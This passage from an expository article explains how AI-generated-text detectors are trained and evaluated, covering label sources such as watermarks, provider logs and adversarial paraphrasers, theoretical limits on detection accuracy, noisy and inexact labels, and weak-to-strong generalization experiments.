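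Mining also depends on the pool being clean, and more so as the detector improves. Suppose a pool of one million "human" documents contains 1,000 that a machine wrote, which would hardly matter in a random sample, and the detector catches 95% of them. At a false positive rate of 2.29%, it flags about 22,900 human documents and 950 machine ones, so 4% of the supposed false positives are mislabeled. At a rate of 0.02%, it flags about 200 human documents and the same 950 machine ones, so 83% are mislabeled. Training on the mislabeled documents would teach the detector to accept machine writing.

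Pangram profits when its reports look good. According to the news site The Decoder (2026), the company charges $0.05 per 100 words for automated access, and the New York Times reported that Pangram's annual revenue had grown 35-fold in a year. The company's latest report, *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026), claims a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one human text in 24,000, a false negative rate of 0.34%, and an AUROC of 0.9916. These three figures can't describe the same scores on the same texts. If 99.66% of machine texts score above a threshold and nearly all human texts score below it, a random machine text outscores a random human one at least 99.6% of the time, which means an AUROC of at least 0.996. The reported AUROC probably comes from a harder set of texts.

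Tests by users of the detector support the claim that false positives are rare. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran Pangram and its competitor GPTZero on university application essays from before the release of ChatGPT. Both seldom labelled those essays "AI". But both can also answer "mixed", and counting that answer as a flag made the false positive rate much higher. For GPTZero, counting "mixed" and accepting low-confidence verdicts raised the rate about tenfold.

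### Training against a paraphraser

Mining finds human texts that look machine-written, while adversarial training produces machine texts that look human. The historical example of adversarial training is RADAR. Hu and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Wu's team later used it as its example of a superhuman detector.

RADAR trains a detector together with a paraphraser, a language model that rewrites passages. A generator writes a set of texts, and the paraphraser rewrites them. The detector then scores the rewritten texts, the original machine texts, and a set of human texts.

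The paraphraser gets a higher reward when the detector rates its passage as more human. A passage that scores 0.2 gets a reward of 0.8. The detector trains on labels of 0 for the human texts and 1 for the machine originals and their rewritten versions. For the same passage, the detector's loss is therefore −ln 0.2, or 1.61, and its next update raises the score. The paraphraser then has to find a different way of writing to get the same reward, and the detector has to learn to recognise that too.

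The labels stay known throughout because the program feeds the paraphraser only machine text, so each rewritten passage comes from two models and no person. Even if a passage fools the detector and would fool every human reader, its label is still 1 (machine-written). A human judge would start to supply wrong labels just when the examples became most useful.

The detector learns only about the disguises this paraphraser produces, applied to text from the generators in its training data. Emi and Spero object that RADAR needs a separate detector for each generator. They are competitors, but their objection is consistent with Russell's later test, in which RADAR caught none of the Claude or o1-pro articles.

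The labels are certain only for machine-written text. If a model paraphrases a student's essay, the result combines the student's ideas with the model's words, so the record of how the text was produced no longer gives a simple label of human or machine.

### Watermarks and provider logs

Developers can use pairs, mining and paraphrasers on text that they requested themselves. Labels for machine text that other people requested have to come from whoever ran the generator. One way to provide them is a watermark, a statistical pattern that the generator leaves in its choice of words. Emi and Spero describe the best-known design, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023.

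Before choosing each token, the generator uses a secret key to divide its vocabulary into "green" tokens and the rest. The division usually also depends on the preceding token, so a token that is green in one place may not be green in another. The generator then slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice, because several words would usually fit. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the division and count the green tokens.

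A person writing without the key will hit green tokens only by chance. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green at each step, then T tokens of human text should contain about γT green ones. The test measures how far the actual count g exceeds this, in standard deviations:

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Take a passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5. Chance would give about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the count is 140, z is 5.7, and the probability of so many green tokens arising by chance is less than one in 100 million. The passage can safely get the label 1. The key holder can also set the false positive rate by calculation, without collecting any human text, since a threshold of z = 4 lets through roughly one human passage in 30,000. (The calculation assumes that tokens behave like independent coin tosses. Passages that repeat the same phrase many times break this assumption,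 and so do human texts that quote watermarked ones.)

The absence of a watermark doesn't justify the label 0. Many generators don't add one, and Emi and Spero point out that some unwatermarked models are openly available, so no rule could now make watermarks universal. They also cite evidence that a watermark may not survive when another model rewrites the text. Watermarks are also harder to detect in short passages. If 14 of 20 tokens are green, the share is the same 70% as before, but at least that many would be green by chance about 6% of the time.

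Suppose that half of 1,000 texts are machine-written and that 30% of the machine-written ones carry a watermark the tester can read. The test identifies those 150 texts, but 350 of the remaining 850 are also machine-written. A missing watermark therefore lowers the probability of machine authorship only from 50% to 41%, and if all the texts without a detected watermark were labeled "human", about two in five of those labels would be wrong.

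A provider's log would certify a text's origin more directly than a watermark. A company that runs a language model could store the model's output and search it for a questioned text. A long exact match would show that the model had produced those words, without relying on a statistical pattern. If the log also contained the user's request, it would show whether the user had pasted in a finished essay for correction or asked for an essay from scratch. A watermark can't distinguish these cases if the model rewrote every sentence. However, only the provider can search its log, users may object to having their conversations stored, and each log covers a single provider. No provider has a log for models that people run on their own computers. As with watermarks, the lack of a match is weak evidence about who wrote the text.

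### Human collections that contain machine text

Human text has nothing comparable to a watermark. The usual evidence is a date, as with the 2021 limit on Pangram's human documents. A date is good evidence for a printed book but weaker evidence for a web page, which its owner can change at any time. Desai and colleagues found web text from before 2022 with machine-written summaries added later, along with spam that was probably machine-translated. They removed both from the human texts they used to measure false positives. They also removed all non-English text because it might have involved machine translation.

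*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used web pages from an early control period as its human text, and checked whether they were human. An open detector had flagged 1,593 of 20,100 such pages, about 8%, which could have been errors or early machine text. Pangram 4 flagged only two of the 20,100, neither of them among the 1,593, so the researchers concluded that the open detector was wrong. The conclusion is reasonable, but it relies on a better detector that caught only 71% of the non-English machine text in their benchmark. A small amount of machine text in other languages could have gone unnoticed.

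Human text collected before an early cutoff date contains no examples of how people write now, after several years of reading and using language models. Pairing each machine text with a human text on the same topic stops the detector from treating a recent topic as a sign of a machine, but it doesn't supply those examples. A developer who wants them needs recent human text, and the date of a recent text can't establish that a person wrote it.

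Desai and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested Google's language model Gemini 4 Carbon as a detector. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 older human-written documents. It also flagged about four of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had classified as human-written, a rate about 50 times higher. Gemini may be less accurate on new writing, or a machine may have written those four articles. The researchers couldn't independently verify who had written them.

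A developer can collect recent text that is reliably human by watching people write or recording every keystroke. This takes too much time and money to replace a pool of 28 million documents, but it could supply enough examples to check whether an older collection is out of date.

### Texts without a history

Most texts that people want to check come with no record of how they were written. In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using a language model. According to Desai and colleagues, the literary magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, investigated by asking Claude whether a machine had written it. The author was later cleared of misconduct. Drafts or a file's version history might settle such a case, but someone who has only the published story must judge by reading it or running a detector on it.

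Researchers who study large numbers of such texts often use a detector to label them. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) divided each book into short windows, ran Pangram 3.3 on them, and used the percentage not labeled "Human Written" as the book's AI score. It classified books scoring above 25% as having substantial machine text. A window lightly corrected by a language model adds as much to this score as one written entirely by the model.

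Such scores may be good enough to estimate how a market is changing, where individual errors matter less. But they are not provenance labels, and a new detector trained on them would learn to imitate Pangram, including its mistakes. Expert readers like Russell's could label a small collection of this kind with few errors, but ordinary readers couldn't. This is the one labelling task where ordinary readers' weakness at detection limits the training data.

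### Edited and co-written texts

Machine editing is probably more common than machine authorship from scratch. Pangram cites an OpenAI study in which two thirds of the writing requests to ChatGPT were to modify text the user had supplied. Even with a complete record of how such a text was written, a labeler may not know whether to call it human or machine-written.

A record of a text before and after machine editing can show how much changed. To train a detector of machine editing, Pangram had three language models apply 303 different editing instructions, such as "Make this more descriptive", to human-written news, reviews, web articles and stories. Because the company had both versions of each text, it could base the label on a comparison between them, and no reader had to guess how much of a text came from a machine. The resulting collection has 60,000 training examples.

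*Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) goes further and keeps a series of versions of each text, from the human original through eight stages of increasing machine involvement. Desai and colleagues report that in the first stage, a language model has changed a median of 2% of the words. They still counted the prose of these texts as machine-written because it had passed through a language model. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only once the amount of editing reaches a threshold. The same text could therefore get opposite labels even if both agreed on which words had changed, so Desai's team didn't score Pangram on edited texts.

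Developers choose where to set a threshold, and they change it. Between versions 3.0 and 3.1, Emi and colleagues made the label "Lightly AI Assisted" harder to trigger. Some texts that received this label in December would have counted as human in late January, even if unchanged.

The categories are unsettled, as translation shows. Emi and colleagues list translation as a form of light AI assistance, but in the same document they class academic writing that had gone through Google Translate as human, so flagging it counts as a false positive. Pangram's announcement of version 3.3 reports slightly more false positives on translated human text and says the company is still working out how to model and report such cases.

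Somebody has to decide whether a student who writes an essay in Korean and has a program translate it into English has written the English essay. More accurate detection wouldn't answer that question, because it is about what the label should mean. Teachers and editors can answer it even if they would do no better than chance at recognising the translation. The record of how each text was produced can then show which texts fit the label.

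## What do wrong or inexact labels cost a detector?

A detector may do badly because its labels are poor, or because the texts contain too little evidence of who wrote them. To judge how much poor labels reduce accuracy, it helps to know how well the detector could do with perfect ones.

### The limit set by the texts

Suppose that people and a generator both answer the question "How was dinner?", and that only three replies ever occur.

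| Reply | Share of people's replies | Share of the generator's replies |
|---|---|---|
| "Great" | 50% | 40% |
| "It was good" | 30% | 60% |
| "Meh" | 20% | 0% |

A detector that sees only the reply and flags "It was good" catches 60% of the generator's replies and wrongly flags 30% of people's. The gap is 0.3, and no other choice of replies to flag gives a larger one. This largest possible gap is the total variation distance (TV) between the two sources. TV is 0 if both sources produce each text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both.

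At any threshold, a detector flags some set of texts, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC, which is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. At best, the curve starts at a height of TV, where the false positive rate is 0, and rises point for point with the false positive rate until it reaches 1. It leaves a right-angled triangle uncovered, and the two short sides of the triangle each measure 1 − TV. The area under the curve is therefore at most

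AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

Even the best possible detector may fall short of the limit. For the dinner replies, the formula gives a limit of 0.755 AUROC, but the best ranking of the three replies reaches 0.69. Sadasivan's team proved that for any distribution of human text, there is some distribution of machine text for which a detector reaches the limit exactly.

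The limit applies to human readers as well as programs, and to any group of writers as well as people in general. Suppose a generator's style is within a TV of 0.1 of the way a group of students writes. However accurate its labels, a detector that catches 90% of the generator's essays must then wrongly flag at least 80% of that group's essays.

The formula follows from the definitions, so the disagreement is about how large TV is for real writing. Sadasivan and colleagues expect it to shrink as generators get better at imitating people. They trained small networks of increasing size on artificial sequences of three tokens, for which they could calculate TV exactly. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 with web text. There are far too many possible texts to estimate TV directly, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. In both experiments, larger models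 had a smaller TV. But this grouping discards most of what a detector would use, and GPT-2 is now a very old generator.

The team behind the green-token watermark also raised a technical objection. A generator usually picks its words with a pseudorandom number generator, a program that computes numbers from a starting value called a seed. The seed determines the output, and a person would almost never write exactly one of the texts that the available seeds produce. Strictly speaking, then, TV is close to 1 and the limit rules out nothing. Sadasivan's team replied that no detector could exploit this in a reasonable time. For any detector that people could actually run, the limit still holds with a negligible correction.

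### Longer texts

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the formula in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, but argue that it underestimates detectors that have more than one sample. For example, someone checking whether a Twitter account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts.

Suppose that 60% of a generator's sentences contain a comma, compared with 50% of people's, and that nothing else differs. For a single sentence, TV is 0.1, and a detector can barely do better than guessing. Given 100 independent sentences from the same source, a detector could flag the source if at least 55 contained a comma. It would catch 87% of machine sources and wrongly flag 18% of human ones. With 400 sentences and a threshold of 220, it would catch 98% and wrongly flag about 3%.

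Chakraborty and colleagues showed that if the two distributions differ at all, the TV between collections of independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows with 1/TV², so if the TV of a single sentence is halved, the detector needs four times as many sentences. This rate suits small differences in frequency, like the commas. If one in ten machine sentences contained something no person would ever write, the TV would also be 0.1, but 22 sentences would be enough to catch 90% of machine texts with no false positives. Chakraborty and colleagues also write that the best detector attains the AUROC limit for any pair of distributions, but the dinner replies are a counterexample.

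Sadasivan and colleagues answered that the extra samples often don't exist, since a teacher can hardly ask a student to write several more essays. Sentences from one document are also related to each other. Chakraborty's team derived bounds for dependent samples too, but dependence can greatly reduce how much information each extra sample adds. For example, if a writer's habit of using many commas gives any two sentences in a text a correlation of 0.05, then 100 sentences provide only as much information as about 17 independent ones, and even an endless text provides no more than 20 would.

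Recent results on ordinary documents support the optimists. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Pangram 4.1's true positive rate was about 97 percentage points above its false positive rate. That gap can't exceed the total variation distance (TV) between the human and machine texts, so TV must be about 0.97 or more for documents like these. The documents averaged 751 words, which gave the detector a lot of text to use. Part of the gap may also come from accidental differences between the human and machine texts in the benchmarks.

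A detector's failure doesn't show that TV is low. Ren's team used a rewriting prompt to cut Pangram's detection rate to 27%, but a different detector might still have caught the rewritten texts. Nobody knows the limit on detection for short or deliberately disguised texts. The limit is clearly high for long, undisguised texts, so a detector that does badly on them has some other problem, possibly its labels.

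### Random mistakes

Take all the texts that look alike to a detector, and let q be the share of them that a machine wrote. With correct labels, the score that minimises the loss is q, as in the earlier example of the 40 identical restaurant reviews. Now suppose that the labeller makes a mistake with probability r, at random and equally often on human and machine texts. A text gets the label 1 if a machine wrote it and the labeller is right, or if a person wrote it and the labeller is wrong. The share of texts labelled 1 is therefore

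q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r = 1/2 + (1 − 2r)(q − 1/2)

As long as r is below one half, this value is above one half exactly when q is. With unlimited data, a detector trained on the faulty labels would therefore classify texts the same way at a threshold of 0.5 as one trained on correct labels. It would also rank texts in the same order, so its AUROC would be the same.

The mistakes do weaken the signal, by a factor of 1 − 2r. Judges who are right 55% of the time have an r of 0.45, which makes the factor 0.1. If a machine wrote 90% of one kind of text and 10% of another, these judges would give the label 1 to 54% of the first kind and 46% of the second. The detector has to learn from a difference of 8 points instead of 80. Random variation in such percentages falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so a signal one tenth as strong takes roughly 100 times as many labels. (For texts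 whose origin is nearly certain, the multiple is higher still, because correct labels for them hardly vary.)

This lets us compare the judges from earlier experiments by price, if we assume that all their mistakes are random. The costs are based on the $2 per article that Russell's team paid and the 25 cents per passage that Clark's team paid.

| Judge | Accuracy | Labels needed to match one correct label | Cost of those labels |
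|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 99.7% | 1.01 | $10 |
| One expert | 91% | 1.5 | $3 |
| Crowd worker after three practice passages | 55% | 100 | $25 |
| Crowd worker after written advice | 52% | 625 | $156 |

Labels from poor judges are cheap individually but are the most expensive way to train a detector. Paying five experts to vote on every text is also wasteful if more texts are available, because having one expert label each text in a larger set would teach the detector as much for less than a third of the price. The network already pools the labels of similar texts during training, which works like a vote.

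Judges may also be worse at recognising one kind of text than the other. The readers in Clark's GPT-3 trials, for example, mostly answered "human". Suppose that judges recognise 80% of human texts but only 40% of machine texts. If a text has probability q of being machine-written, they label it "machine" with probability 0.2 + 0.2q, which is never more than 0.4. A detector trained on these labels would flag nothing at a threshold of 0.5, not even text that was certainly machine-written. It would still rank texts correctly, so the developer could fix the problem by resetting the threshold on texts of known origin.

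### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Readers also share some mistakes, such as taking clumsy grammar as a sign of machine writing. Suppose machines wrote 40% of the clumsy texts in a collection, but readers label 55% of those texts "machine-written". With 100 such labels, there is about a 13% chance that fewer than half are "machine-written", in which case the detector would learn by luck that clumsy texts are usually human-written. With 10,000 labels, the share will almost certainly be between 54% and 56%, so the extra data makes the detector more likely to learn the readers' mistake.

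Two sets of labels with the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how well they train a detector. If judges are right 55% of the time and their mistakes are random, a detector with enough data can approach the best accuracy the texts allow. If their mistakes all follow a simple rule, the detector can lower its loss by learning that rule, and if it learns the rule perfectly, it will be right 55% of the time. Real judges are somewhere in between. The participants in Jakesch's experiments agreed with each other only slightly more than chance, so most of the variation in their verdicts was probably random. But random errors average out as the dataset grows and shared ones don't, so a bias that is hard to notice in 100 labels can determine what a detector learns from a million.

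Labels taken from records can also contain such patterns. For example, the machine-written summaries that Desai's team found on old web pages would all get the same wrong label.

### Labels that are right but inexact

Wu's team is mainly concerned with a different defect, inexact labels, which give the right class but not the degree to which the text belongs to it. In the mixed texts they used, human-written sentences replaced a random quarter of the sentences in each machine-written text, but the label remained 1. Wu's team would prefer a "golden" label that approximates the share of machine content, which would be 0.75 here. By the same reasoning, a text that is 30% machine-edited would get 0.3.

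If a detector already scores a three-quarters machine-written text at 0.75, training on a label of 0.75 leaves the score unchanged. A label of 1 pushes the score up for the whole text, including the sentences a person wrote. Suppose half of the training texts are human, half are mixed in this proportion, and all are the same length. One fifth of all human sentences then belong to texts labelled 1. If the detector judges single sentences, that label is plainly wrong for these human sentences, although it was only inexact for the text as a whole.

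Wu and colleagues argue that the problem extends well beyond mixed texts, because generators trained on human writing produce human-like passages even when nobody edits them. As evidence, they show that RADAR's internal representations of human texts overlap with those of texts from several generators, particularly for mixed texts. RADAR's scores for human texts cluster near 0, while its scores for human-like machine texts spread over the whole range from 0 to 1.

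These scores are equally consistent with exact labels and hard cases. As with the identical restaurant reviews, a text can have a correct label and a low score when the words alone don't show who wrote it. If a generator wrote the whole text, 1 is the correct label, however human the text looks. RADAR's limitations may also explain some of the overlap, since in Russell's comparison Pangram separated human articles from machine articles that RADAR missed. A more informative test would vary the machine share of the mixed texts and check whether the scores change with it.

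The other evidence comes from label smoothing, a common technique that slightly softens hard labels. With a smoothing factor of 0.05, the usual formula changes 1 to 0.975 and 0 to 0.025. Wu and colleagues used that factor to train ChatGPT-D, a detector built on the language model RoBERTa, on mixed texts from several generators. Smoothing improved detection in most settings. They reason that the smoothed labels are closer to the correct ones, so the hard labels must have been inexact.

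Smoothing brings only half of the labels closer to the golden labels. The label of a mixed text moves from 1 to 0.975, slightly closer to 0.75, but the label of a human text moves from 0, which was exactly right, to 0.025. With equal numbers of both, the average distance from the golden labels stays at 0.125. Smoothing also stops a network from pushing its scores ever closer to 0 and 1, whether or not the labels are exact. That can help any network that has few examples and might otherwise memorise them, and Wu's team trained their detectors on only a tenth of each collection. The detectors did improve, but that would be expected whether smoothing helps by compensating for inexact labels or by preventing memorisation.

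Another of their results suggests that inexact labels can still be useful. Detectors trained on the mixed texts, all labelled 1, recognised other mixed texts better than detectors trained on the unmixed originals. The benefit of training on relevant examples apparently outweighed any harm from the inexact labels.

### Statistical repairs

The literature on training with wrong labels is large, and Wu and colleagues tried two of its methods on ChatGPT-D. One was co-teaching, which trains two networks side by side. In every batch, each network picks the texts with the lowest loss and passes them to the other to learn from. The idea is that mislabelled texts tend to have a high loss, so they get left out.

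The other was sharpness-aware minimization. Before each update, this method looks for the small change to the network's weights that would increase the loss the most, then calculates the update using the changed weights. This trains the network to keep its loss low even if its weights shift a little, which makes it less likely to depend on memorised labels.

Neither method helped, and in most cases they made the detector worse. Wu's team think this happened because the methods are meant for labels that name the wrong class, and these labels named the right one. This is convincing for co-teaching, which discards texts with a high loss. If no labels are wrong, those are just the difficult texts, such as machine texts that look human, and Emi and Spero searched millions of documents to find texts of that kind. The explanation is less convincing for sharpness-aware minimization, which researchers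 originally proposed to improve networks in general, including those trained on correct labels. Its failure may have had more to do with the settings or the small training set.

Wu's labels came from records, so the experiment also doesn't show whether these methods would help a detector trained on people's guesses. They might help if the mistakes are scattered, but co-teaching could do harm if readers share the same mistakes. Once the networks had learned the readers' rule, co-teaching would keep the texts mislabelled under that rule, because their loss would be low, and drop the correctly labelled exceptions, because their loss would be high.

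*Multiscale Positive-Unlabeled Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023) introduced MPU, a method for handling inexact labels on short texts. It is based on the observation that very simple machine texts closely resemble human ones, so it is doubtful that every short machine text is a clear example of machine writing. MPU borrows from positive-unlabelled learning, which was developed for data where only one class has reliable labels. Human texts are the reliable class, called "positive", and short machine texts are additionally marked as "unlabelled".

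Positive-unlabelled learning assumes that a share of the unlabelled examples, say 30%, resemble the positive class, here human text. The training program first calculates the loss as if all the unlabelled texts were machine-written. It then uses the human texts to estimate how much of that loss comes from the 30%, and subtracts it. Training therefore pushes the detector less strongly to give a high score to every text like "Great food, friendly staff". MPU adjusts this correction to the length of the text. It does not assume that anyone got a text's origin wrong. Its developers concede that the texts do have definite labels, and that completely unclassifiable ones are rare in their benchmarks and of no practical interest.

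Wu and colleagues included MPU in their comparisons. The percentages below are the share of machine texts caught at a 1% false positive rate, averaged across several generators.

| Training data and test | ChatGPT-D | MPU | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectRL (ChatGPT text), single sentences | 9% | 31% | 34% |
| DetectRL (ChatGPT text), whole texts | 21% | 65% | 71% |
| Essays (GPT4All text), single sentences | 11% | 14% | 26% |
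| Essays (GPT4All text), whole texts | 41% | 54% | 70% |

MPU did much better than ChatGPT-D on DetectRL, a benchmark of abstracts, news, stories and reviews, and somewhat better on essays. MPU was designed for short texts, so its advantage should be largest on single sentences, but in percentage points it was larger on whole texts. Some of the advantage may come from other differences between the two detectors, such as what each had learned before Wu's team trained it further. RADAR, which learns from hard labels and an adversarial paraphraser, beat MPU on average in all four comparisons. This shows that a detector can do well without softened labels, though it doesn't prove that hard labels are better, because RADAR is also a larger network.

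### What the label should measure

No statistical method can determine what an exact label for a mixed text would be. The share of machine content is only one candidate, and Wu and colleagues admit that it is imperfect when the machine changed only single words and clauses. Another problem is that their full definition counts only machine content that is distinguishable from human writing, so an essay generated entirely in a perfectly human style would have a golden label close to 0. A record of how the text was produced could not supply this label, because the label depends on what someone is able to distinguish. It would also mislead a teacher who wanted to know whether the student had written the essay.

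Labels could also be based on the amount of editing, which Pangram measures by comparing word sequences before and after a language model edits a text, allowing for inexact matches. Desai and colleagues count even lightly edited prose as machine-written, but they separately label the text's ideas, meaning what the author decided to say, including the claims, events and organisation. Three imaginary essays show how much these rules can differ.

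| How the essay came about | Share of machine words | Label for prose | Label for ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student writes 400 words and a model changes 8 of them | 0.02 | Machine | Human |
| A student lists the arguments and a model writes the essay | 1 | Machine | Human |
| A model lists the arguments and a student writes the essay | 0 | Human | Machine |

The choice of rule affects how accurate a detector appears to be. Desai's team found that ProseLens, a detector trained to judge prose, recognised 93% of fully machine-written texts but only 48% of mixed texts, in which a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or edited the prose. Some of the mixed texts had only light edits, so ProseLens could be marked wrong for calling a text human when a person had written nearly all of its words. IdeaLens, a related detector trained on labels for ideas, correctly attributed the ideas to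 a person in 93% of the mixed texts.

Whether a hard label loses anything also depends on what the user wants to know. Desai's team asked language models to estimate how much of a text was machine-written, and counted the text as machine if the estimated share was at least 0.5. Under that rule, labels of 1 and 0.75 give the same verdict on a text that is three quarters machine-written. The softer label matters to someone who wants the share itself, perhaps an editor deciding how much of an article to have rewritten.

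Labelling the source of a text's ideas requires a different kind of record from labelling the source of its words. TwiceTold, one of the collections Desai's team used, contains stories that people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas. IdeaLens recognised the machine's part in only 68% of texts of this kind. A keystroke log would record a person typing every sentence, and comparing drafts would reveal no machine editing. To label the ideas correctly, the developer would need the conversation in which the model proposed them.

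## Can a detector learn more than its weak supervisor knows?

A supervisor's random mistakes average out over many labels but patterned mistakes remain, so it takes experiments to find out how far a detector can surpass a real supervisor. In the best-known experiments, which introduced weak-to-strong generalization, Burns and colleagues used small language models instead of people as the weak supervisors.

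### Three training runs

Burns's team, then at OpenAI, used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had taken about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. For every task, the team trained three models:

1. The weak supervisor was a small model, which they fine-tuned (trained further for one task) on correct labels. It then labelled examples it had not seen.
2. The student was a large model, which they fine-tuned on the supervisor's labels.
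3. The ceiling was the same large model, fine-tuned on correct labels.

They then calculated how much of the distance between the weak supervisor and the ceiling the student had covered. They call this the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

In a hypothetical case, readers label texts with 60% accuracy, a detector trained on their labels reaches 75%, and the same detector trained on provenance labels reaches 95%. Training on the readers' labels has gained 15 of a possible 35 points, so the PGR is 15/35, or 0.43. The PGR would be 0 if the detector did no better than the readers, and 1 if it matched the detector trained on provenance labels.

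A PGR doesn't measure whether a detector is good enough to use. If experts label with 91% accuracy, the detector trained on their labels reaches 94%, and the ceiling is 98%, the PGR is also 0.43. But that detector misclassifies 6% of texts, while the one trained on ordinary readers' labels misclassifies 25%.

Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task.

| Task | PGR with plain training | What helped |
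|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes/no questions about language, ethics and common sense | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | An added "confidence loss" |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size | Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size |
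| Predicting which of two ChatGPT answers a person preferred | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Further training on the conversations without the ratings |

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every combination of task and model size. But the gains were smallest on the third task, the only one whose labels recorded people's preferences. The team suspects that pretrained models don't clearly represent which response people prefer. Continuing ordinary language-model training on the conversations, without ratings, raised the PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2. A detector's developer could do the same with a large unlabelled mixture of human and machine texts.

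In chess, students trained by very weak supervisors sometimes played worse than the same model without fine-tuning, so their performance gap recovered (PGR) could be positive even though training on the weak labels had made the model worse. A detector trained on readers' guesses should therefore also have to beat a perplexity-based detector that uses no guesses.

### The confidence loss

Plain training rewards the student for matching the supervisor, including where the supervisor is wrong. To counteract this, Burns and colleagues added a second term to the loss, which rewards the student for agreeing with its own verdict:

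L = (1 − α) · CE(p, w) + α · CE(p, h)

CE is the cross-entropy loss, p is the student's score and w is the weak label. The student's own prediction h is 1 if p is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The weight α started at 0 and rose over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students. Using this loss is equivalent to training on a blended label, (1 − α)w + αh.

Suppose a detector scores a machine-written text at 0.80, but the supervisor's label is 0.3. In plain training, the label is 0.50 below the score, so the update lowers the score sharply. With α at 0.75, the blended label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825. The update then raises the score slightly, and the detector keeps its correct verdict.

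The same term also makes it harder for the supervisor to correct the detector's mistakes. If the detector scores another machine text at 0.20 and the supervisor correctly labels it 0.9, the blended label is only 0.225. The method works if the student is usually right when it confidently disagrees with the supervisor, as it usually was on the language tasks. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. On some datasets the loss made little difference or hurt performance, especially when supervisor and student were close in size.

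Burns's team set the threshold so that the student's verdict was 1 for exactly half of each batch, because half of their examples had that answer. For other mixtures, they recommend estimating the share from the weak supervisor's labels. In detection, that would fail with readers who mostly answer "human", like those in Clark's GPT-3 trials. A developer who trains on matched pairs already knows the share, so doesn't need the estimate.

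### How a student can outperform its teacher

Fine-tuning starts from a network that has already learned a great deal from text. Suppose one signal inside a detector's network tracks machine authorship and another tracks clumsy grammar. Readers' labels partly correlate with both signals, but they also contain random errors, made when a reader was tired or clicked the wrong button. Training strengthens any signal that helps predict the labels. Nothing in the text predicts the random errors, so the network can fit them only by memorising individual texts. On new texts, the detector therefore still relies on clumsy grammar but does not repeat the random errors.

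Burns's team found that fine-tuning a large model on weak labels made the correct distinction easier to read from its internal values, even though the labels were often wrong. They measured this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal values without changing the network. A probe trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the original model, and a new one reached 78% after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole original model on correct labels gave 82%. A developer with many readers' labels and a small number of provenance labels could fine-tune a detector on the readers' labels first, then train a probe on the provenance labels.

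It is less certain that a language model represents machine authorship. Web pages discuss ethics and common sense at length, but seldom mention whether a machine wrote them. Burns and colleagues worried that their language tasks were too easy because the models might have seen similar questions and answers in pretraining. They therefore ran a test on photographs, using a student pretrained without labels. The supervisor, an old image classifier, was right 56.6% of the time. The student reached 64.2% and the ceiling was 74.9%, a PGR of 0.42. So a student can outperform its supervisor on a distinction that was not labelled in pretraining, provided that its training has produced suitable internal features.

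Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a result about the size of the gain. They measure error as the average squared difference between two sets of scores. The misfit is the difference, measured in this way, between the student's scores and the supervisor's. Under their assumptions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

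In other words, the student improves on the supervisor by at least as much as it fails to match the supervisor's labels. For example, suppose that machines wrote all the brochures and people wrote all the letters, and that a student detector can tell only whether a document is a brochure or a letter. It must then give all brochures one score and all letters another.

| Text | True label | Readers' score | Student's score |
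|---|---|---|---|
| Brochure A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Brochure B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Letter A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Letter B | 0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The student fits the readers best by giving each kind of text the readers' average score. The readers' error is 0.215 and the misfit is 0.09. The student's error is the difference between them, 0.125. At a threshold of 0.5, the readers are right about two of the four texts and the student about all four.

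Now suppose the readers score both brochures 0.3 and both letters 0.6. The student can match these scores perfectly, so the misfit is 0, the student gains nothing, and it is wrong about every text. The student could not reproduce the readers' errors in the table because they were inconsistent within each kind of text, but here the errors follow a rule that the student can express.

The theorem assumes that labelled data is unlimited and that the student finds the best possible fit to it. It also assumes that the student could produce the correct scores, and that its possible scoring rules form a convex set, which means that it could produce any weighted average of two of them. The set is convex if the developer trains only the network's last layer, but generally not if every weight changes. Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for finite data and a student that can only approximate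 the correct scores, which has extra error terms. In their experiments, the gain matched the misfit closely.

Detector training usually minimizes cross-entropy rather than squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the result to cross-entropy, and so to classification, in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. They also covered students whose scoring rules don't form a convex set by averaging several students, which adds an error term that vanishes as the number of students grows.

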